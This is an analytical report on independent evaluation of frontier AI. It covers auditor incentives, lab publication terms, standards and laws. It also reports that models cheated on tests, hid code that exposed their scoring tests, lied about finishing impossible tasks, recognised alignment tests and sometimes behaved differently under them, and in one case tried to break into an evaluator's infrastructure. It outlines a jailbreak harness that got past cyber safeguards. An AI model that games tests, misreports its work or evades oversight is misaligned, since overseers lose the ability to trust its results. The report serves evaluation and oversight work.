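The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to randomly move about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years, while the rest stayed on the old one.

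Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement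 didn't come just from hiring more honest people.

Studies of other industries found similar results, although they lack random assignment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the rating agency Moody's, which began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, with its rival S&P, which went on charging investors until 1974. Between those years, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds, and the gap disappeared once S&P charged issuers too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses nearly 17,000 factory inspections. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, and also when the same inspector had been there before. The second result suggests a risk for embedded assessments, which are partly intended to make testers familiar with the lab.

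The effect in Gujarat probably wouldn't be the same size in AI. The auditors there were commercial firms competing for cheap, routine work, and many factory owners just wanted a certificate. METR turns down fees, and many of its staff presumably took the job because they worry about AI. A second person can also check a chimney reading by measuring again the same week, but there is no comparable measurement of whether a model is deceptive, and two careful teams can disagree.

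However, that last difference makes honest reporting harder to check in AI. An evaluator has to decide whether an odd answer was a lie or a misunderstanding, and whether ten failures in a thousand are worrying. Someone who likes the lab's staff can favour the kinder interpretation every time without noticing, and repeating the measurement would not prove them wrong.

The lesson that carries over best is to change the terms auditors work under instead of relying on their character. Anthropic's proposals for assigned evaluators and shared funding would do part of this. Random assignment would be hard at present because only one or two organisations may be able to do a given job. Repeat checks are more practical. A second team could rerun a random tenth of an evaluator's tests on the same checkpoint, without the evaluator knowing in advance which tenth. But the lab would have to give another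 team access, and the Gujarat trial can't show how well repeat checks would work alone because it introduced all its changes together.

### Who approves the report

A published finding can harm a lab. NPR reported that METR's November review of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research caused alarm in the field and led to calls for new regulation. A lab that controls publication can prevent such harm, no matter how independent the testing was.

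OpenAI's terms for outside testers have changed a good deal in a year. In November 2025 it published excerpts from its contracts with them, which it called illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. In September 2026 it set out principles for outside assessments, which would give labs time to fix a problem before publication and let them request redactions, as Constantin reported. The terms of the pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce followed in November. The table compares what each set of terms would mean if an evaluator found something damaging.

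| Terms | What OpenAI can do before publication | After a damaging finding |
|---|---|---|
| Contract excerpts, November 2025 | Approve or refuse the text in writing; treat all results from unreleased models as confidential | The evaluator can publish only if OpenAI agrees |
| Principles, September 2026 | Take time to fix the problem; request redactions | The evaluator publishes later, possibly with less evidence |
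| Apollo Research's pilot, November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; decline to confirm what staff said | The evaluator publishes its conclusion and explains how any redactions affect it |
| Transluce's pilot, November 2026 | Read the report in advance; request redactions of non-public information | The evaluator publishes if the finding concerns a released model; otherwise only OpenAI and its board's safety committee see it |

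The 2025 excerpts define a non-public model as one that OpenAI hasn't released by the date when the tester wants to publish, and they cover individual snapshots as well as whole models. If an evaluator finds that a new model deceives its users and OpenAI cancels it, the results stay confidential unless OpenAI agrees to release them. If OpenAI ignores the warning and sells the model, the tester at least has a better claim to publish. The public could therefore hear less about tests that led OpenAI to cancel a model than about tests it ignored. Results from an early snapshot could also stay secret after a later version went on sale.

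In one of the excerpts, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. That would be fairly generous in most industries, but OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 in little more than one year, so a warning published after two would probably come too late to be of much use.

In practice, labs have been less strict than such terms allow. METR's conclusions about Codex-Max and about Anthropic's risk report both passed the labs' review unchanged. But people can read only the assessments that labs approved. A lab's record of approving reports would be more convincing if the lab also published how many it had refused.

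The September principles have a better justification for delay. If an evaluator finds a prompt that gets a model to help with a bioweapon, publishing it immediately would help people who want to build one. Software security has a similar custom. Project Zero, Google's security research team, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not the company has finished. Without a fixed deadline, a lab could keep delaying publication by saying it was still working on a fix.

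Delaying publication also makes sense only for some findings. An attacker can exploit a hole in a filter, but can't do much after learning that a lab's safety argument relies on weak evidence. A lab has no comparable safety reason to delay a report about weak evidence, although it may still want time to correct factual mistakes.

Both November pilots give evaluators more control over the text than the 2025 excerpts did. Transluce has editorial control over its report. If it disagrees with OpenAI about a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The published terms give OpenAI a right to "request" redactions, but Transluce expects that this could limit the evidence it can share, so the right clearly has some force.

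The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the biggest restriction in Transluce's pilot. Labs' internal use of unreleased models was one of the main reasons for sending evaluators inside. Transluce will give the committee a complete, unredacted report, which is better than telling only OpenAI's managers any bad news about those models. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and outsiders will have no way to know whether it acted on the report.

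Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest errors, and any careful investigator would want a second source anyway. But if three engineers separately told Apollo that staff routinely ignore a certain alarm, no document recorded it, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that it had asked for confirmation and been refused.

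Evaluators sometimes have their own reasons to withhold a result. SecureBio leaves out details that could help someone make a biological weapon, after checking them against a list of dangerous topics or consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. It states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the lab's, to stop anyone from taking its findings out of context. Readers can therefore see who decided on each cut and whether it protects the public or a company.

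### The right to explain one's own limits

The 2025 contract excerpts counted "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information. A tester bound by that clause couldn't tell readers what the contract barred it from writing unless OpenAI agreed or had already made the terms public.

Keeping an evaluator's terms secret causes a problem even when the lab has nothing to hide. If a report doesn't mention sabotage, the evaluator may have looked for it and found none, lacked the access to look, or found some and had to leave it out. Without knowing the terms, readers can't tell which of these happened, and will probably assume the evaluator looked and found none.

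Apollo Research and Transluce insisted on the right to describe the restrictions placed on them. Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of its pilot. It will publish two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. Transluce will list which of its requests were approved and declined, explain how those decisions affected its conclusions, and document its working conditions using AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

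The right discourages labs from hiding things. If OpenAI cuts the evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, Apollo can tell readers that the cut weakened their ability to check it. OpenAI then has to consider whether the evidence would embarrass it more than the gap would. Apollo has already used this right. In early December it complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, EconoTimes reported. Under the 2025 excerpts, that complaint would have been a breach of contract if the details were confidential.

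An evaluator can write that redactions "meaningfully" affected its conclusions, but readers won't know whether the redacted text described a minor bug or a severe problem. If an evaluator used strong language only when it had found something bad, the language would reveal that it had, and the lab might object to that too. The safest practice is to describe every restriction in the same plain way, including the ones that turned out not to matter.

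### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers while it was preparing to let outside evaluators in. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 1 October 2026, reported that OpenAI had accused them of giving confidential information to a third-party AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said they had violated company protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

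The three were Jasmine Wang, Korbak and Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were the former evaluators who had moved to OpenAI. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) linked all three to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

On 8 October the fired researchers published an open letter denying that they had mishandled anything. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, according to a TechCrunch report from that day relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They wrote that the way people were talking about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that, until the week before, had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI". *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), an agency report carried by BNN Bloomberg,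 gave a stronger version of their complaint, that the company had fired them for warning about the dangers of AI.

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had dismissed them after an investigation. It said the decision had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* also reported the researchers' fear that safety staff would now hesitate to speak up.

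The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can reasonably forbid its staff to send secrets to outsiders, even well-meaning ones, and a lab that ignored such leaks would find it harder to trust its evaluators. But OpenAI made the accusation, ran the investigation and decided the penalty. Both accounts could also be partly true if the researchers shared something that colleagues had long shared informally but that the rules, read strictly, had always forbidden.

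The dismissals could affect outside testing whichever account is correct, because an engineer who has just watched three colleagues leave will probably hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. Critics disliked OpenAI's list of employees whom Apollo may speak to, but it might help a little, since anyone on it has clear permission to talk. It doesn't help an engineer who has noticed something wrong and isn't on the list. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator, with protection for those who follow it, would be more useful to that engineer than a general assurance that OpenAI welcomes concerns.

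### Testing without a contract

Researchers who use a model as ordinary customers avoid most of these ties. They don't need the lab to approve their drafts, and their access doesn't depend on an invitation the lab could withdraw. But they can still lose their accounts, because labs' terms of service generally forbid users to get around safeguards or produce dangerous material, and researchers have to try both to test whether the safeguards work.

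*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) described the risks researchers faced. Companies could suspend their accounts or sue them, for instance under American laws against computer hacking. Several companies protected people who looked for conventional security holes, such as a way to steal another user's data, but that protection often didn't cover people who tested whether the model gave racist advice or helped to build a bomb.

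"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two kinds of protection for outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a lab would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed rules for reporting what they found. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to close their accounts for such work. Labs can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by reading their prompts, so an independent body, such as a university, could vouch for researchers in advance. This would also stop a lab from approving only researchers it expected to report favourably on it.

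A year later, Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) addressed what should happen after a researcher finds a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* compares AI with software security, where people have spent decades working out how to report bugs. Someone who discovers that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison may not know whom to tell. Posting the prompt online could help a poisoner, and emailing one company does nothing about other chatbots on which the same prompt may work.

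The 2025 paper makes three proposals to deal with this:

- Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that a company could reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it was.
- Companies would run disclosure programmes that covered a wide range of flaws and gave researchers a legal safe harbour.
- A shared system would pass each report to every company and other party that the flaw might affect.

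OpenAI's confidential bug bounty for GPT-5.5's biology safeguards fell well short of a broad disclosure programme. It gave entrants permission to attack the model and a reason to do it well, but it covered only one narrow kind of flaw. Such a bounty helps the lab fix its product, while a broad programme would also let researchers warn other labs and eventually the public.

Under a safe harbour, people who want to copy or misuse a lab's model could pose as researchers, and staff would have to sort the useful reports from the rest. The conditions can address some of this, for example by limiting how many answers a researcher may collect and excluding anyone who harms real users. The lab's promise also binds only the lab, so a prosecutor or a third party could still bring a case against a researcher. A safe harbour would also give researchers no more access than customers already have. Unreleased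 models, training records and internal monitors would remain closed to everyone without a contract, including the researchers who are freest to publish.

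## What a test result can show

An evaluator with no ties to a lab and complete freedom to publish can still get the wrong answer. A model may pass a test by cheating, fail it because a necessary file was missing, or behave unusually well because it detected that it was being tested. To judge a result, a reader needs to know what the evaluator was trying to establish and how they checked for such errors.

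### Three claims and the set-ups they need

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which advises outside evaluators, distinguishes three claims that a test might support: that a model has some ability, that its safeguards can withstand some kind of attack, or that one model outperforms another. A test set-up that suits one claim can give misleading results about the others.

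An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should give it as much help as a capable user would. Much of that help comes from the harness, the tools, prompts, memory and control code through which the model works. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when its harness used compaction, a way of preserving the important details of a long job, so an evaluator without it would have underestimated the model.

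To compare two models, an evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring, budget and harness the same. METR does this when it measures time horizons. When it added tasks and moved to new testing software, it also retested models, because otherwise a change in the measurement could have looked like a change in the models. However, a shared harness may not get the best performance from either model, so an evaluator can rank the models correctly and still underestimate both.

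The result of a safeguard test depends on the attacker's skill and resources. UK AISI's experts spent six hours developing the trick that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the trick to each malicious request and kept it working through long exchanges. A tester who had only typed in the same requests might have reported that the safeguards held. The playbook also warns against the opposite mistake of giving the attacker more resources than a real one would have, which exaggerates the danger.

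OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test through Codex, since its customers are likely to use the models that way. This is sensible, but an evaluator who used only Codex would be relying on OpenAI's idea of how people use its product. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test a model's inclinations, such as a tendency to deceive. That is a large gap, because most tests for loss of control are about inclinations as well as abilities.

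### How much the budget matters

A model can think longer and try more things when an evaluator allows it more tokens. In UK AISI's tests on simulated networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, as OpenAI notes in the playbook. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the tests did not show the most the models could do. A model that stays below a lab's danger threshold on a small budget may cross it on a larger one.

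For this reason, the playbook recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. In an invented example, an attempted break-in costs $50 and works one time in 50. An attacker would pay $2,500 on average for each successful break-in, which many criminals could afford, even though the success rate is only 2%.

Extra effort by testers can also make a score too high. If they keep adjusting their prompts until a model solves a particular set of tasks, the prompts may work only on those tasks. The UK AI Security Institute and METR guard against this by using one set of tasks to refine the set-up and another to measure the model.

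### Models that cheat

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR runs it six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization then uses AI models, keyword searches and staff to look for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, much of it spent on repairs and checks.

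The checks can change the result a great deal. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. After reviewers disqualified the successes it got by cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
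| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these methods is clearly right. A model may cheat on a task it could have done honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low. But excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours.

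In one run, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. An evaluator has to report such cheating as well as correct the score for it, because the cheating is useful evidence for a customer who might not want a model that behaves this way.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so the institute thinks the way a lab trains a model affects cheating more than the model's ability does. When staff asked the models about their cheating, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

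The institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its figures. This is reasonable assurance, but reviewers can be fooled. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes skimming some runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed wrong at first because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but on closer inspection they didn't match the code.

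### Refusals, leaked answers and faulty tasks

A refusal can look like a lack of ability. If a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 40 of the other 80, its score is 40% of all the tasks but 50% of those it attempted. Evaluators should give the number of refusals so that readers can calculate both scores.

Contamination can inflate a model's score. The model may have seen the tasks or their answers during training, or may find them online during the test. The playbook recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and suggests checking beforehand whether the model can recite details of a task.

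Some tasks are broken, with missing files, unreliable tools or a marking scheme that rejects correct answers. UK AISI once gave a model a cyber task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed because the institute had secured the system well. The task was worthless as a measure of hacking skill, but it showed how far the model would go when it was stuck.

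Even a sound task may be a poor guide to how well a model does ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, whereas most jobs depend on other people and unwritten knowledge. METR found that AI agents did much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A long time horizon therefore overstates what a model can do in an office.

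### Models that recognise a test

A careful evaluator can look for and correct most of these problems. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because the evaluator can't easily observe what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag by giving it questions in a setting where a high score might lead people to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model had an incentive to score below 50%, but it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. However, in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% of the samples that lacked the incentive to fail. In some samples, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval".

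The threat Apollo used to tempt the model therefore seems to have alerted it to the test. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would have sandbagged if it had believed the threat. The model got only 0.4% of answers wrong. Even if all of those came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, it was right more than 99% of the time in those samples. That is fairly reassuring, unless the model also recognised the test in those samples and didn't write it down.

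On 2 December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported tests of newer models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) repeated the figure. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concluded that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected.

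The 96% figure is alarming, but a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it. A cautious model might raise the possibility every time and still act as though the situation were real. Its behaviour in the test may also be a good guide to its behaviour with customers if it wonders about tests nearly as often while working for them. If it rarely does, the institute has mostly measured how the model behaves when it thinks it might be in a test.

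Such rates are also hard to compare across reports. In the GPT-5.5 system card, Apollo found at least moderate awareness in 22.1% of all its samples, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. Forkast reported that when Apollo later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. That 43% is almost double the 22.1% in the GPT-5.5 system card, presumably because Apollo had changed its tests, its scoring or the checkpoint.

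The drop to 16% isn't necessarily good news either. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. OpenAI warned in its system card that a lower rate could be a bad sign, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Anthropic has found evidence of such unstated recognition with a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words. Apollo Research noted that the translations showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although the model had never mentioned it.

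### Does awareness change what models do?

A simple correlation can't show whether a model behaves better because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research at first found that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in samples where it mentioned being tested. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* later traced the pattern to differences between the test scenarios, since there was no correlation within a single scenario. Some scenarios were presumably both more artificial and less tempting than others.

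Experiments give better evidence because researchers change the model's awareness of being tested and keep the scenario the same. Removing o3's remarks about tests from its reasoning nearly doubled its rate of covert action. Anthropic suppressed internal signs of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of bad behaviour.

An experiment by peralice needed no special access. On a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative, and the figures come from a single task.

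*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them worse.

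These two findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at the test's purpose by disclosing that the benchmark measured how agents behave. A model that wrongly infers that an exercise measures persistence might push past a warning it would obey in real use. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, depending on what it infers the tester wants.

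OpenAI benefits from the conclusion that its tests make models look worse than they are. The comparison also requires decisions from real use that closely match those in the tests, which are hard to find. But Hsu and Arnesen studied long tasks for agents, while Apollo's tests looked for deception, so the direction of the error could well differ.

Models' awareness of being tested also helps explain why Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, which Ivanov quotes, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much from the tests. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had observed so far.

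When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than its bad behaviour, because it may be behaving well only to impress the tester. A model that attacks somebody despite that suspicion is harder to excuse, which supports the advice of Järviniemi and colleagues not to dismiss such misbehaviour.

### What 300 clean runs prove

If an evaluator runs a model 300 times and it never does anything dangerous, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 1%. This assumes the runs are independent, so a model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of *n* clean runs in a row. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. When *n* is large, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

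That may be good enough for a tool that a few people use under supervision. A popular model is another matter:

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number of failures could be zero in every row, but the evaluator can't rule out the figure in the last column. To be 95% confident that a model used a million times a day fails no more than once a day, the evaluator would need three million runs without a failure, about 3,000 times as many as METR does to estimate a time horizon.

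The bound also assumes that each run adds new information. METR's roughly 1,000 runs consist of six attempts at each of about 170 tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so repeating those tasks added very little. If repeats added nothing in a test for dangerous behaviour, 1,000 clean runs would count as only about 170, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to about 1.8%.

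The bound is weaker still if the evaluator's monitor misses some failures. If the monitor catches only half of them, the evaluator has to double the bound, so 300 apparently clean runs would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 2%.

Evaluation awareness weakens the result more than either. The calculation gives a bound on failures in situations like the test, and real use is different if the model can tell the two apart. In a pessimistic case, a model suspects a test in 96% of runs, always behaves well when it does, and never suspects one with real users. Only 12 of the 300 runs would then show how it behaves with users. For 12 clean runs, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22%, or up to 220,000 failures a day at a million uses a day.

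Real models are unlikely to recognise every test, but if one did, even three million clean runs would show only that it behaves well in tests. The evaluator would learn more by making the test realistic, or by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, than by running the test again.

### Do outsiders measure better?

Labs and outside evaluators have sometimes reached different results on the same model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on deliberately difficult prompts and found that it followed OpenAI's cyber safety policy 97.5% of the time on artificial prompts and 92.8% of the time on prompts from real use. UK AISI, however, found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI provided.

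Both results can be correct. OpenAI measured how well the model's training held up over many prompts, while UK AISI looked for one attack that would get past the safeguards every time. The second result matters more if the worry is a skilled attacker, who needs only one method that works. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented UK AISI from checking the final set-up. Other outside red-teamers confirmed that the final safeguards blocked the serious attacks they had found earlier, but this is weaker evidence than a new search for attacks would have been.

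Apollo and OpenAI also got different impressions of GPT-5.5's honesty. When Apollo gave the model an impossible programming task, it lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI studied its agents' internal coding work and found the new model slightly more misaligned in most categories, with no evidence of severe misalignment. The fault Apollo exposed might be rare in daily work. OpenAI's study gave a better idea of that work but could easily have missed the fault.

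An outside tester and a lab sometimes agree on a result and disagree only about the reason for it. UK AISI and Anthropic did so over the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5, as did METR and Anthropic over the low risk in July 2026. An outside tester may also have to rely on the lab's own figures, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the tester's independence can't make those figures more accurate.

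Labs usually have better tools than outside testers. They can compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and search a model's internals for awareness that it doesn't express. But outsiders have less reason to stop looking once a result is convenient. Neither better tools nor independence protects against a broken task or a model that hides its cheating.

Agreement between a lab and an outsider is also weaker evidence when they share methods. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably helped METR get more out of the model. But if that set-up held the model back, both could have underestimated the model. An outsider who also builds a separate harness and writes new tasks has a better chance of catching such a mistake.

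## Standards, legal duties and who must act on a finding

An evaluator can measure a model correctly and still have no way to make the lab respond. Since 2025, evaluators, labs and lawmakers have been writing rules for outside assessment. Most of these rules cover how outsiders should examine a lab, and few cover what anyone must do if the examination reveals a problem.

### Two standards for outside assessments

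The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum working conditions for outside evaluations, such as the time allowed for testing. An evaluator can publish how the conditions a lab offered differ from the standard, as Transluce plans to do after its pilot at OpenAI. According to GovAI, the forum has since endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for them.

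AEF-1 can show that evaluators had decent working conditions, but not how much confidence their conclusion deserves. Two teams might both get 20 days, but one might read the lab's training records while the other relies on a manager's description of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell such assessments apart. Its 48 authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The paper defines an audit as a check of a company's safety claims and practices as a whole, with deep access to non-public information.

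The table applies the levels to the claim that OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide its reasoning. METR had to take this claim on trust when it tested the model. The third column is an illustration and does not come from the paper.

| Level | What the audit offers | How an auditor might check the claim | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Ask the lab, and report its answer as an assumption | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
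| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a wider look at company-level risks | Read training records and question the staff who ran the training | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, more of the company's systems and processes | Choose which records to inspect and compare them with the lab's use of computing power | Not yet feasible |
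| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Establish that the lab has no hidden training run and has not altered its records | Not yet feasible |

These assurance levels describe how far a reader can rely on the result. They are easy to confuse with AL1 to AL3, the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed in the same month, which describe what a lab gives its testers.

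Even AAL-1 would be a big change for companies that disclose no outside testers. OpenAI's autumn pilots go beyond it in some ways, since evaluators can read internal records and talk to some staff. But each pilot covers a narrow subject, and AAL-2 also calls for a broader view of the company. AAL-4 may not be achievable for a long time, because the auditor would have to rule out deception by a company that owns the computers and keeps the logs.

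Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. An auditor would list the conditions on which a conclusion depends, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when one no longer held, such as when the lab replaced its monitoring system. This suits AI better than a yearly certificate, which could be out of date within weeks.

### Labs that help to write their examiners' rules

OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can use to check AI companies. OpenAI calls such checking a "critical missing trust layer". It also helped found the Frontier Model Forum and takes part in several other standards bodies. Illinois lawmakers negotiated amendments to the state's frontier AI bill directly with Anthropic, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions.

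An obvious objection is that companies shouldn't write the standards they will be assessed against. A lab could benefit without blatant manipulation, by favouring criteria that its existing paperwork meets or that only a large company can afford to meet.

These criteria may also acquire legal force. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but auditors of frontier AI have none yet, so whoever writes the first widely used set will largely decide what an Illinois audit involves.

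The labs reply that nobody else knows the systems well enough. This has some merit, since METR needed inside knowledge to find one of the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring. An outside committee could easily write a rule about logs that don't exist, or overlook the log it most needs to cover.

But an engineer at the lab can explain which records show an agent's permissions without also deciding what counts as a pass. Someone else can decide how many missed alerts are too many. AEF-1 was written by evaluators, who have an interest too because demanding standards create work for them, though they at least have no model to sell.

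Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The American accounting profession largely policed itself until the energy company Enron collapsed and Congress created the board in 2002. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could take away an auditor's accreditation. Labs could contribute what they know to its standards, but the government would have the final say on them.

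### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can choose to show compliance by following the Act's code of practice. In a passage GovAI quotes, signatories promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

The code lets a lab skip outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process, a comparison the lab makes itself. The second is when the lab searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do the work. A company that doesn't sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must still comply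 with the Act but can try to show this in another way.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A lab that used no outside evaluators could presumably comply by saying so. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

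Illinois's law, SB 315, copies much of the California approach and adds an annual audit of large developers by an independent third party. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, describes the audit as covering both compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls.

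The auditor must determine whether the lab followed its published framework, made the required disclosures and gave suitable senior staff the power to carry out its promises. The report must describe any material departures from the rules and recommend improvements. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the lab can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

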